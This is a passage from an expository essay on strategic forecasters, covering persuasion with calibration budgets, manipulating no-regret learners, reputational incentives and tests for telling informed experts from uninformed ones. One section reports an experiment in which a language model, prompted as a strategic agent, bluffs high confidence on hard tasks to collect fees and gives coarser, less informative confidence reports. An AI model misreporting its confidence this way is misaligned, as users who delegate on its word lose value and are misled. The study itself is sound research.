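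A larger budget never hurts the forecaster, and it can also help the user. Feng and Tang construct a case with three kinds of event. A quarter have a 10% chance of happening, half have an 85% chance, and a quarter are certain. The user can bet heavily against the event, play safe, make a moderate bet on it or stake everything on it. The moderate bet is worth making only if the forecast is at least 90%, and staking everything is worthwhile only if it is 100%. The forecaster earns 5 when the user bets against the event, 0 when the user plays safe, 1 when the user makes the moderate bet and 2 when the user stakes everything.

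| ECE budget | Report for 10% events | Report for 85% events | Report for certain events | Forecaster's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.025 | almost 0% | 90% | 90% | 2 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | almost 0% | 90% | 100% | 2.25 | 2.2 |

With no budget, the forecaster has to pool the certain events with the 85% ones to justify a report of 90%. It uses the first 0.025 to make the unlikely events look almost impossible, which harms the user. With another 0.025, it can overstate 85% as 90%. It no longer needs the certain events to raise the average, so it reveals them, and the user profits by staking everything. But if the budget exceeds 0.05, the forecaster calls some of the 85% events certain, and the user's expected loss has no limit. A user would have to know a lot about the forecaster to choose the right budget.

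### What a user without regret has still lost

Jain and Perchet defend trusting calibrated forecasts on the grounds that a user who does so has no regret. For each report, they compare what the user earned on the days it was given with what the user would have earned by taking any other single action on all those days. If it rains on 60% of the days when the forecaster says 60%, the best single action for those days is the best action for a 60% chance of rain, which the user took.

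The guarantee holds under a weaker condition than full calibration. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome across all the occasions when the forecasts lead a user to take a given action. For example, a forecaster might say 65% on half the days when the marquee goes up and 85% on the other half, while it rains on 75% of the days in each half. These forecasts pass, although neither number is calibrated, and the user still couldn't gain by replacing one action with another every time.

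However, the weaker condition does not let a forecaster with a stake gain any more from persuasion. Tang and colleagues show how to convert any forecaster that meets it exactly into a fully calibrated one with the same payoff. In this case, the conversion replaces both numbers with 75%. They also show how a forecaster can learn persuasive forecasts from past data without first learning the whole process that produces the events. With one user, a forecaster using this method earns nearly as much as one who knows the process and is restricted to the same class of forecasts.

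The no-regret benchmark leaves out the information the forecaster withheld. In the pooled rain example, the user gains zero by acting on the 60% days and would gain zero by not acting, so the user has no regret. With truthful forecasts, the user would have gained 0.5 a day. Regret compares the user's actions only with other responses to the same reports, and the user can't tell the 80% days from the 20% days when both are reported as 60%.

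A user might drop the calibration test and learn from experience what to do after each report. Many standard learning methods mostly choose the action that would have earned the most so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) calls such methods mean-based. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that methods can guarantee vanishing regret against every fixed action and still be open to manipulation. Jain and Perchet show that a forecaster can always earn at least the persuasion payoff from a mean-based user, and sometimes more.

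In their example, the chance of rain is again 20% or 80%, and the user has four actions, suited to a very low, fairly low, fairly high or very high chance of rain. The forecaster earns 2 whenever the user takes either extreme action. It earns 4 if the user takes the "fairly low" action and it rains, or the "fairly high" action and it stays dry. Otherwise, those two actions earn the forecaster nothing. If its reports are calibrated, the forecaster can't earn more than 2 on average.

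To do better, the forecaster tells the truth for the first half of the game and then swaps its two reports:

1. In the first half, the user learns to take the "very low" action after a report of 20% and the "very high" action after 80%. The forecaster earns 2 a day.
2. In the second half, the forecaster says 20% on the 80% days. The user's experience still suggests that rain is rare after this report.
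3. After one eleventh of the second half, it has rained on more than 25% of all the days with a report of 20%. The user switches to the "fairly low" action, although the real chance is 80%, and the forecaster now expects 3.2 a day. The same happens in reverse after reports of 80%.

The forecaster averages 28/11, or about 2.55, over the whole game. The user averages 6.4 a day in the first half and 3.6 in the second, or 5 overall. By the end, rain has followed half of the reports of each kind, and the best single action would also have averaged 5. The user therefore has no regret, although it would have averaged 6.4 throughout if it had known what kind of day it was. A calibration test would have detected the swap. The user with the marquee is safe from this trick because it acts after a report only while rain has followed that report at least 60% of the time, so the forecaster can't get the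 marquee up on more than 75% of days.

A stricter standard, called swap regret, closes this loophole. For each action, it measures how much better the user could have done by switching to another action in the rounds where they took it. On the days when the user above took the "fairly low" action, the chance of rain was 80%, so the "very high" action would have earned 6.4 instead of 3.8. Hartline describes a general way to turn any method without ordinary regret into one without swap regret. Following calibrated forecasts also keeps swap regret low, since *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) shows that the calibration error limits the user's swap regret.

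Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove that when the user has no swap regret, the sender can get at most the persuasion payoff, plus an amount that vanishes along with the regret. Their proof assumes that rounds are independent and that the user has no private information. But in the rain example, a sender who gets the persuasion payoff still gets the rental on 75% of days, and the user gains nothing.

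## Forecasters rewarded only for being relied on

Many forecasters, such as consultants, pundits and AI assistants, gain when people trust them and keep using them, but face no score or calibration test. People judge these forecasters by whether they seem well informed, which gives them some reason to be accurate. But forecasters who want to look well informed don't always want to share what they know.

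### Looking well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model a forecaster who cares only about its reputation for ability and has no stake in any decision. The forecaster receives a signal and makes a report, and an evaluator later compares the report with the outcome and updates their opinion of the forecaster.

Suppose the rain forecaster's instruments read "wet" or "dry". An able forecaster's reading is right on 90% of days and a weak one's on 70%. The two kinds are equally common, and the forecaster doesn't know which it is. Its reading therefore has an 80% chance of being right. With a base rate of 50%, a wet reading implies an 80% chance of rain and a dry reading a 20% chance, as in the original example. If the evaluator expects an honest report of the reading, a correct report raises the probability that the forecaster is able from 50% to 56%, and a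 wrong one lowers it to 25%. The forecaster therefore wants to be right, so it reports its reading.

In a rainy season with a base rate of 90%, the forecaster no longer reports honestly. The chance of rain is still 69% after a "dry" reading, so the forecaster reports "wet" whatever the reading. An evaluator who understands this learns nothing from the report. Yet the reading would have been useful to any user who should act only if the chance of rain exceeds some threshold between 69% and 97%. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in this example honest reporting is possible only if the base rate is between 20% and 80%, and that the upper limit equals the average accuracy of the readings.

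Honesty is also unusually easy to sustain in this example, because the forecaster has only two things to say. Suppose instead that it predicts a temperature that is usually 20°C, its instrument reads 30°C, and its best guess is 25°C because the instrument is often wrong. If the evaluator expects to hear the raw reading and rates the forecaster by how close it came, the forecaster does better to claim a reading of 25°C. If the evaluator learns to correct for this, the forecaster has a reason to shift its report again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, full honesty is almost never an equilibrium. One exception is when nothing is known in advance, as with a wind that is equally likely to blow from any direction, because the forecaster then has no expected answer to shift its report towards.

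The forecaster can still convey some information. In the temperature example, there is always an equilibrium in which it says only whether the day will be warmer or colder than usual. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of this work, found that the most informative equilibrium had at most two messages, which conveyed the direction of the forecaster's information but not its strength. An evaluator who interprets "warmer" correctly has a calibrated forecast, even though the forecaster gives the same answer for readings of 21°C and 35°C. A forecaster that only wants the highest expected reputation doesn't gain from this on average, because it does equally well in every equilibrium.

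A forecaster who knows its own ability may instead exaggerate. When the base rate of rain is 80%, an able forecaster with a "dry" reading puts the chance of rain at 31%, and a weak one puts it at 63%. If each predicted the more likely outcome, only able forecasters would say "dry", so saying it would prove ability even if it rained. Weak forecasters would therefore start saying "dry" too. In the most informative equilibrium, a weak forecaster with a "dry" reading sometimes says "dry" and sometimes "wet".

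Adding rivals doesn't necessarily help. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters who care about their ability relative to rivals have the same incentives as those who care only about their own, if their errors are independent and their payoffs depend on actual abilities. The result doesn't cover a market that gives all its business to the forecaster with the best reputation.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful. However, some of their behaviour did not fit the standard theory.

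### A principal who can only keep or dismiss

The evaluator in these models reacts to reports but doesn't set the rules. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) gives the evaluator more control. In its example, a politician watches a forecaster through one election and then decides whether to hire that forecaster for the next. The politician wants to hire only an able forecaster, but every forecaster wants the job.

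Suppose the forecaster receives one clue a week about which of two candidates will win. An able forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time and a weak one's 60%. A politician who could see three clues would hire only if all three were right, which happens to 51% of able forecasters and 22% of weak ones. Two right out of three is a bad sign because it is more common among weak forecasters. But if the politician has to rely on the forecaster's reports, every forecaster will report its first clue all three weeks. Then 80% of able forecasters and 60% of weak ones are hired.

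Deb and colleagues prove that, if the politician doesn't randomise, the best rule is to ask for one prediction at a well-chosen time and hire the forecaster if the prediction is right. The reason is easiest to see for the last report. For each possible report, the rule must specify whether the forecaster gets the job if candidate A wins and whether it gets the job if B wins. If a report secured the job either way, every forecaster would make it, and no forecaster would make a report that lost the job either way. The remaining reports amount to a bet on A or a bet on B, and the forecaster bets on the candidate it thinks more likely to win. A forecaster who is 55% sure makes the same bet as one who is 95% sure, so the politician can't learn how confident either one is.

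The timing matters because weak forecasters catch up.

| Clues before the prediction | Able forecasters who are right | Weak forecasters who are right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 25 | almost 100% | 85% | 15 points |

The politician does best by asking the forecaster after five or six clues have arrived and ignoring anything it says later. This works well for identifying able forecasters but poorly for getting a forecast, because the forecaster has no reason to share what it learns afterwards.

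The politician needn't promise to follow the rule. If forecasters say nothing meaningful except at the chosen time, the politician has no reason to listen at any other time, and hiring someone who was right is in the politician's interest anyway. The result also holds for many kinds of ability and evidence, as long as the event has only two possible outcomes. With three outcomes, the politician can sometimes do better by first asking the forecaster to rule one out.

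Randomising the hiring decision can help a little. With three clues, the politician could always hire after a correct prediction made at the second clue, and hire with a probability of 83% after a correct prediction made at the third. Forecasters whose first two clues agree would then predict immediately, and able forecasters are more likely to do so. This raises the difference between the hiring rates of able and weak forecasters from 24.8 to 25.3 percentage points. Payments would help far more. If a forecaster claims to be able, the politician could require them to accept a bet on their first clue, at odds where an able forecaster breaks even on average and a weak one expects to lose more than the job is worth.

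### An agent that predicts its own success

In both of these models, the outcome becomes known whatever the forecaster says. The Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues removes this assumption. The forecaster is an AI agent that predicts whether it can do a task, and the user finds out whether it was right only by giving it the task. With the numbers from their experiment, each round goes as follows:

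1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user either pays it a fee of 0.10 to attempt the task or does the work themselves at a cost of 0.50, which always succeeds. A completed task is worth 1.
4. If the user delegated, they see whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise they learn nothing more.

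The user should delegate if the chance of success is at least 60%, the same threshold as for the marquee. The agent collects its fee even if it fails. There are two rounds, and the user is unsure whether the agent is able and whether it is honest. Easy tasks make up 80% of an able agent's work and 20% of a weak agent's. An honest agent always reports what it knows, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees.

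### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it claims high confidence if this gets it the task. Its best choice in the first round is less obvious, because a failure might cost it the second fee.

Suppose the user expected honest reports from every agent. The user would then take a high report to mean an easy task, and would blame any failure on the bad luck that strikes 15% of easy tasks. An agent could therefore falsely claim high confidence and earn the fee without hurting its reputation. An honest low report would lose the fee and make the agent look weak, because weak agents get more hard tasks. If the user had started with a 50% probability that the agent was able rather than weak, a low report would lower it to 20%. The agent therefore prefers to bluff, so universal honesty can't be an equilibrium. For the first round,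 the proof assumes that the two sides never settle on a final-round equilibrium when another would be better for both.

### When the agent overstates its confidence

A user may keep delegating even if they know that every strategic agent bluffs. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it is able. Then half of all tasks are easy and produce high reports, and another quarter are hard tasks on which a strategic agent bluffs. After a high report, the chance of success is ⅔ × 85% + ⅓ × 15%, or about 62%, which is just enough to justify delegating.

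How much the agent bluffs in the first round depends on whether its reputation would survive a failure. If the user trusts it so much that they would delegate again anyway, it bluffs on every hard task. If a failure would end the relationship, the agent has to weigh the two fees. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − δ the weight on the second. When the user expects every strategic agent to bluff, a low report looks like proof of honesty and secures the second fee. Bluffing secures the first fee but has an 85% chance of losing the second, so it pays if

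$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta > 0.46$$

A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then excuse every failure and bluffing would be safe again. With even odds on both honesty and ability, the formulas of Arghal and colleagues imply that the agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. In a small range of cases, an agent that bluffs on every hard task would lose the user's trust even if it succeeded. In those cases, it bluffs on every hard task only if it values the first fee more than the second.

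### When the agent understates its confidence

If the user delegates only when the agent reports high confidence, an agent with a hard task can keep a probable failure off its record by admitting low confidence. This incentive to avoid evidence makes the agent more honest about hard tasks and, in equilibrium, never leads it to understate its confidence on easy ones.

For that to happen, the user must treat a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, so this is possible only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. The strategic agent then reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some of the hard ones. A high report now makes the user less likely to delegate, which helps the agent avoid a recorded failure. Such equilibria exist in theory, but they require the user to delegate more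 readily when the agent reports low confidence, which few people would do with a real assistant.

### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. In the prompt, they explained the game, told the model that it was strategic and able, and gave its true chance of success, so that it could not report falsely by misjudging itself. They also instructed it to maximise its weighted fees and, before choosing a report, to state what it expected to earn in each round from either choice. They varied the user's beliefs about honesty and ability and the weight on the first fee, and presented each kind of task 20 times for each of 100 combinations, for a total of 4,000 trials.

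The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 combinations. The table compares its bluffing with the equilibrium, for users who trust the agent enough to delegate after a high report.

| Effect of a failure on the user's trust | | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
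| | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust ends | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Equilibrium (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The close match in the lower half at small values of δ is partly a coincidence. The equilibrium rates behind that 57% range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold, but even when its reputation was safe and the weight should have made no difference.

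The forecaster bluffed less than the theory predicts, largely because it overestimated how hard the user was to fool. When its own estimates gave the two reports different expected payoffs, it chose the better one 95% of the time. But when the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at about 68%. When its second fee was also certain, it expected to receive less than half of that fee.

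The model rarely understated its confidence. Of its 33 low reports on easy tasks, only 7 were the best choice against a rational user who knew how it reported. Those 7 were best because they avoided the risk of a damaging failure. Most of the others were mistakes.

### What the user loses

Compared with doing the task themselves, the user gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. At the model's average rates, an able agent's bluffing reduces the user's gain from 0.20 to about 0.15 a round. A weak agent has many more hard tasks to bluff about, so its bluffing turns a gain of 0.05 into a loss of 0.15.

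Arghal and colleagues extend this calculation to both rounds and to a mix of honest and strategic agents that matches the user's beliefs. They find that a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what they would have gained from an honest agent. Lost information accounts for 71% of this loss, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent reported would lose about 48% of the potential gain. The share due to lost information rises from 59% when the user thinks the agent is probably dishonest to 95% when they think it is probably honest.

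These figures rest partly on assumptions. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where two thirds of the loss occurs. They also assumed that weak agents report as the able agent did. In a smaller test where they told the model it was weak, it bluffed 11 points less often.

### Real questions and a prompted objective

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some several times, both when simply asked for its confidence and when the questions were tasks in the first round of the game.

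| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19, but most of the increase came from less accurate answers rather than higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. The drop in the third row is better evidence of withholding, because it shows that the model's stated confidence became less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its reports also became coarser. In the game, 56% of them claimed complete certainty and 94% were multiples of ten percentage points, whereas only 10% were multiples of ten under the plain request.

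Both experiments used a single model, and no real user took part. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Across five versions of the prompt tested on the simple tasks, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of the hard ones. The headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing.

The larger limitation is that the researchers gave the model its motive and told it that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows that the model will misreport its confidence to serve a goal it has been given, but not that it would adopt such a goal unprompted. Arghal and colleagues reply that nobody has to write the goal down, because training on users' approval has produced manipulation and flattery in other studies. Testing whether such training also distorts stated confidence would require removing the instruction. This model held back mainly because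 it underestimated how much the user trusted it, so a more capable model given the same instruction might well bluff more.

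## What calibration tests miss, and what a second forecaster reveals

A forecaster that must pass a calibration test can't bluff as freely as one that only wants to be hired. But passing doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, because one with no information can pass whatever the outcomes are.

### Passing without information

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make their calibration error shrink to zero on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and the paper took seven years to appear.

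The forecaster has to randomise. Suppose it followed a fixed rule, and rain fell whenever the forecast was below 50% and never otherwise. The observed frequency of rain would be 100% for the low forecasts and 0% for the rest, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 points. A forecaster who picks its number at random each morning avoids this, because the weather may depend on its method and its past forecasts but not on that morning's draw.

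Hart found a short proof in 1995, which treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each morning it could work out the chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%.
2. Rounding changes each forecast by at most 5 points. Over enough days, luck adds an expected error of at most another 5, so the calibration error is at most about 0.1.
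3. With a fixed number of days and a finite list of allowed forecasts, each player has finitely many strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies. If the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, including random ones, it also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

The last step is surprising because having a solution for each case doesn't normally mean having one solution that works for all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N. For example, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 0.1, and 8,000 days, or about 22 years, are enough for 0.05. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but other researchers have found explicit methods.

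In the rain example, an uninformed forecaster can't tell 80% days from 20% days, so for any forecast it uses regularly, rain falls on about half of the days it gives that forecast. To stay calibrated, it must end up forecasting close to 50%. Unlike a forecaster who quotes the base rate, it doesn't need to know that rate in advance, and it still passes the calibration test if the weather changes.

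### Why harder tests fail too

Adding more checks can catch some forecasts that a calibration test misses, but it does not solve the problem. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but checking only the days after dry ones would show that it always rains then. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a single randomised method can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer could carry out.

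The problem extends beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test reaches a verdict by a fixed date and has at least, say, a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever process generates the weather. Sandroni (2003) shows in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that an uninformed forecaster can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on every sequence of outcomes.

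A one-day test shows why. It must pass a forecast of 50% whether or not it rains, because otherwise it would fail a truthful forecaster at least half the time when the chance really is 50%. An uninformed forecaster can therefore say 50% and always pass. For longer tests, the proof starts from the fact that a forecaster who knows the process behind the weather can pass by reporting its probabilities. This holds even if the process is picked at random and the forecaster knows only the odds of each, because a random choice among processes is itself a process. A version of the minimax theorem then implies that one strategy works whatever the process is. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, as Foster and Vohra point out, because a random choice among such tests is another test of the same kind.

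Later proofs removed the fixed deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, allowed the principal to wait any length of time before rejecting a forecaster. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, allowed the verdict to depend on the entire infinite record. All three results assume that the forecaster knows the test and that a truthful forecaster passes, with high probability or with certainty, under every possible process.

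| Result | When the verdict comes | What the verdict may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | By a fixed date | Outcomes and the forecasts actually made |
| Olszewski and Sandroni | Rejection after a finite time, with no upper limit | Anything except predictions that depend on data not yet observed at the time of rejection |
| Shmaya | Possibly only after an infinite record | Outcomes and the forecasts actually made, combined by any Borel rule |

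A Borel rule can be built in countably many steps from checks on finite stretches of the record. Any test a principal could use in practice is a Borel rule.

### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can fail

A principal can avoid these results only by dropping one of the assumptions behind them. One option is to ask for more than a daily forecast. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, giving the chance of rain after every possible history. For a period of 30 days, the theory contains more than a billion probabilities, only 30 of which will apply to the weather that actually occurs.

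The principal fixes an infinite list of weather sequences, such as all those with finitely many wet days. For each sequence, it marks the records that start the same way but later differ. It makes each shared opening long enough that all the marked records together have a probability of at most ½ under the forecaster's theory. It then repeats this with limits of ¼, ⅛ and so on, and rejects the theory if the actual record is not on the list but is among the marked records every time. A correct theory has no chance of being rejected. But however a forecaster randomises over theories, it is certain to fail on some sequences, because the principal uses the same list to mark records for every theory.

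These sequences form a large set only in a topological sense, and such a set can still have a probability of zero. Olszewski and Sandroni also note that if the forecaster can name a finite number of processes, one of which governs the weather, it can choose a theory that will probably pass any test of this kind. So the test guarantees that an uninformed forecaster can fail, but not that it is likely to. Some versions reject in finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn that the time needed can be extremely long and depends on the forecaster, so the principal can't set a deadline.

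A principal that knows something about the weather can restrict the processes it will consider. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) does this for processes in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. A forecaster then needs to report only its daily forecasts. With any such restriction, a truthful forecaster may fail if the real process isn't one the principal considers.

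Tests can also exploit a forecaster's limited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that an uninformed forecaster can reliably pass only by solving very hard problems. The outcomes encode a large number followed by a list of its possible factors. If the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster who didn't consider it likely. To be sure of passing, an uninformed forecaster would have to factor the number. Cheating can therefore require far more computing power than testing does, but ordinary events rarely encode the answers to such problems.

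### Paying for results instead of testing

A principal may not need to find out whether a forecaster is informed. Olszewski and Pęski (2011), in *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts*, consider a user with a default action and a forecaster who could earn a fixed amount elsewhere. The forecaster cares only about its pay. Their contract has three parts:

1. The forecaster chooses a number of grace periods, during which the user can't dismiss it.
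2. The user acts on the forecasts, pays the forecaster what it could have earned elsewhere and adds a small bonus in proportion to the user's own gain.
3. Once the grace periods are over, the user dismisses the forecaster for good if the user's average gain after these payments falls below what the default action would have brought.

Suppose the rain forecaster could earn 0.1 a day elsewhere. The user with the marquee gains 0.5 a day from truthful forecasts, so the arrangement lasts. The flat forecaster and the coarse forecaster each cost 0.1 a day and bring this user nothing, so the user dismisses either one after the grace periods. The losses before a dismissal last a limited time, so they don't affect the user's long-run average.

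Olszewski and Pęski prove that, when neither side discounts the future, a menu of such contracts gives the user nearly what it would get without an incentive problem if the forecaster is informed, and at worst slightly less than it would have earned alone if the forecaster is uninformed. The user may never learn which kind it hired. If the two sides discount the future, no menu fully achieves these guarantees. The user can get closer to them as both sides become more patient, but only if it can stop using a forecaster and rehire the same one later.

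The small bonus also discourages an informed forecaster from withholding information. A forecaster that rents out marquees could withhold enough to gain extra rentals, leave the user just above the point at which the forecaster would be dismissed, and lose only part of its bonus.

### Checking one forecaster against another

The principal needs to pick out the 80% days to expose the coarse forecaster, and a second forecaster's reports can make this possible. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a cross-calibration test in which several forecasters announce their forecasts at the same time, each as a narrow range. The principal groups the days by the combination of forecasts. A forecaster passes if, in every combination that keeps recurring, the frequency of rain falls within the range that forecaster announced.

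Suppose the truthful forecaster and the flat forecaster take this test together.

| Truthful forecaster | Flat forecaster | Share of days | Rain on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Each forecaster is calibrated when tested alone. In the joint record, the truthful forecaster is right in both rows and the flat one is wrong by 30 points in both. A record of 100 days is enough to make this clear. The top row would contain about 50 days, about 40 of them wet. If the flat forecaster's 50% were the true chance of rain on those days, 40 or more would be wet only about once in 84,000 tries.

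Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever other forecasters do. An uninformed rival, however it randomises, is certain to fail under all but a topologically small set of processes. If two forecasters keep giving clearly different forecasts, the frequency of rain can't match both, so the rival can pass only by staying close to the true probabilities on all but a finite number of days. The impossibility results don't apply because the rival doesn't know what the truthful forecaster will say, and so doesn't know exactly what test it faces.

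The test does not limit how long a rival can last. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* (2008) sets such a limit with a simpler comparison. The principal multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. If 24 of 30 days turn out as the truthful forecaster expects, its product is about 325 times the flat forecaster's. This method doesn't help if both forecasters are bluffing, because it still picks one of them.

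Even then, no two uninformed forecasters can both pass a stricter version of cross-calibration, except on a topologically small set of sequences. However, this version can fail a truthful forecaster whose probabilities approach the edge of a range. It also requires forecasters to randomise independently, because otherwise they could coordinate and both pass.

Cross-calibration can't distinguish withholding from honest ignorance. Suppose two truthful forecasters each have an instrument that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors and a base rate of 50%. When both say 80%, it rains on 94% of days, so both fail. Each fails because the other has additional information, even though neither withheld anything. According to *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), it is an open problem which general classes of tests can identify the better informed of two agents. Two informed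 forecasters who both say 50% every day would pass, because the record contains only that pair of forecasts and it rains on half of the days.

### How much more one forecaster tells the user

A failed test doesn't show how much the missing information is worth. Feng and colleagues measure this with the informativeness gap, which is the most that any user could gain on average by following one forecaster's reports instead of another's. They standardise users' payoffs so that the payoff from any one action differs by at most 1 between rain and dry weather.

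For two calibrated forecasters A and B, the gap in favour of A is

$$\text{gap}(A,B) = 2\,\max_t\,\bigl[S_A(t)-S_B(t)\bigr]$$

where S(t) is the average amount by which a forecaster's reports fall short of t, counting reports above t as zero. At t = 50%, the truthful forecaster's reports fall short by 0.3 on half of all days, so S is 0.15. It is 0.05 for the coarse forecaster and zero for the flat one. The truthful forecaster's gap is therefore 0.3 over the flat forecaster and 0.2 over the coarse one. A user who bets on rain or dry weather every day, winning or losing 0.5, would gain exactly these amounts by switching to the truthful forecaster.

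If the gap between two calibrated forecasters is zero in both directions, they are equally informative in Blackwell's sense. Feng and colleagues also extend the formula to miscalibrated forecasters by correcting for the difference between each report and the observed frequency. With this correction, the extreme and coarse forecasters each have a gap of 0.2 over the other, because they suit different users.

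The principal can estimate the gap from forecasts and outcomes alone, without knowing what its users want. But the gap measures only differences between reports. Two informed forecasters who both say 50% every day have a gap of zero, although either could have given some user an extra 0.3 a day.

### Combining forecasts that each leave something out

A user can learn more from several calibrated forecasters together than from any one of them alone. Guo and colleagues give an example with three equal blocks of days. One forecaster says ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔ in the three blocks, and the other says ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓. If both are calibrated, it must rain on ⅔ of the days in the first block and ⅔ of the days in the last, because each is the only block where one of the forecasters says ⅔. Each forecaster says ⅓ in the middle block and in one of these rainier blocks. It must rain on ⅓ of the days across those two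 blocks, so it can never rain in the middle one. The user can work this out even though neither forecaster ever says 0%. The user with the marquee can then act in two blocks instead of one, which doubles its gain from 0.11 to 0.22 a day.

Combining forecasts can also undo some deliberate withholding. Suppose two informed forecasters both rent out marquees and use the pooled reports that left the user with no gain, saying 60% on every 80% day and on half of the 20% days. If each tosses its own coin to choose those 20% days, together they produce this record:

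| Reports | Share of days | Rain on those days |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 60% | 62.5% | 68% |
| One says 60%, the other 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Both say 20% | 12.5% | 20% |

A user who keeps records for each combination will learn to act only when both say 60%, and will gain 0.25 a day, half of what truthful forecasts would be worth.

The user can recover part of this gain without seeing any outcomes. When one forecaster says 20%, the other says 60% half the time. Since it rains on 20% of these days, it rains on at most 40% of the days when they disagree. It must then rain on at least 64% of the days when both say 60% for reports of 60% to be calibrated. Acting on those days therefore guarantees a gain of at least 0.125 a day.

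Guo and colleagues generalise this reasoning. For any set of calibrated forecasters, they find the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff across all the chances of rain that calibration allows. Calibration imposes only linear constraints, so linear programming can find the rule efficiently. The guarantee is never worse than the payoff from following the best single forecaster, apart from an allowance for calibration error. It can be lower than the payoff available to a user who knows how the forecasters' information is related, which here is 0.25 rather than 0.125. The user can also learn the rule over time from forecasts alone, if the combinations of forecasts come from a stable distribution.

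If the two forecasters share one coin, their reports are identical and the user again gains nothing. They have a reason to share it, because the marquee then goes up on 75% of days instead of 62.5%.

### Calibeating

Another approach is to improve a forecaster's reports without knowing anything about the weather. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) start by splitting the Brier score into calibration error and refinement, which reflects how well a forecaster sorts the days. Anyone can reduce calibration error to zero, so they argue that a principal should look for expertise in the Brier score, which includes both parts. They ask whether someone can remove a forecaster's calibration error while keeping its sorting. They call this calibeating, because the new forecasts beat the originals' Brier score by the amount of the calibration error.

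Each day, the new forecaster looks at the original report and announces how often it has rained so far on days with that report. With the extreme forecaster's reports, this soon produces the relabelling that removes all their extra Brier loss. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is exactly as hard as a standard problem in online learning. For the Brier score, the total loss added by having to learn grows only with the logarithm of the number of days.

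Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* examines whether these guarantees extend from the Brier score to other proper scores. The calibration guarantee extends to any bounded proper score, because the calibration part of such a score is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration part, and so vanishes whenever the Brier part does. This result doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

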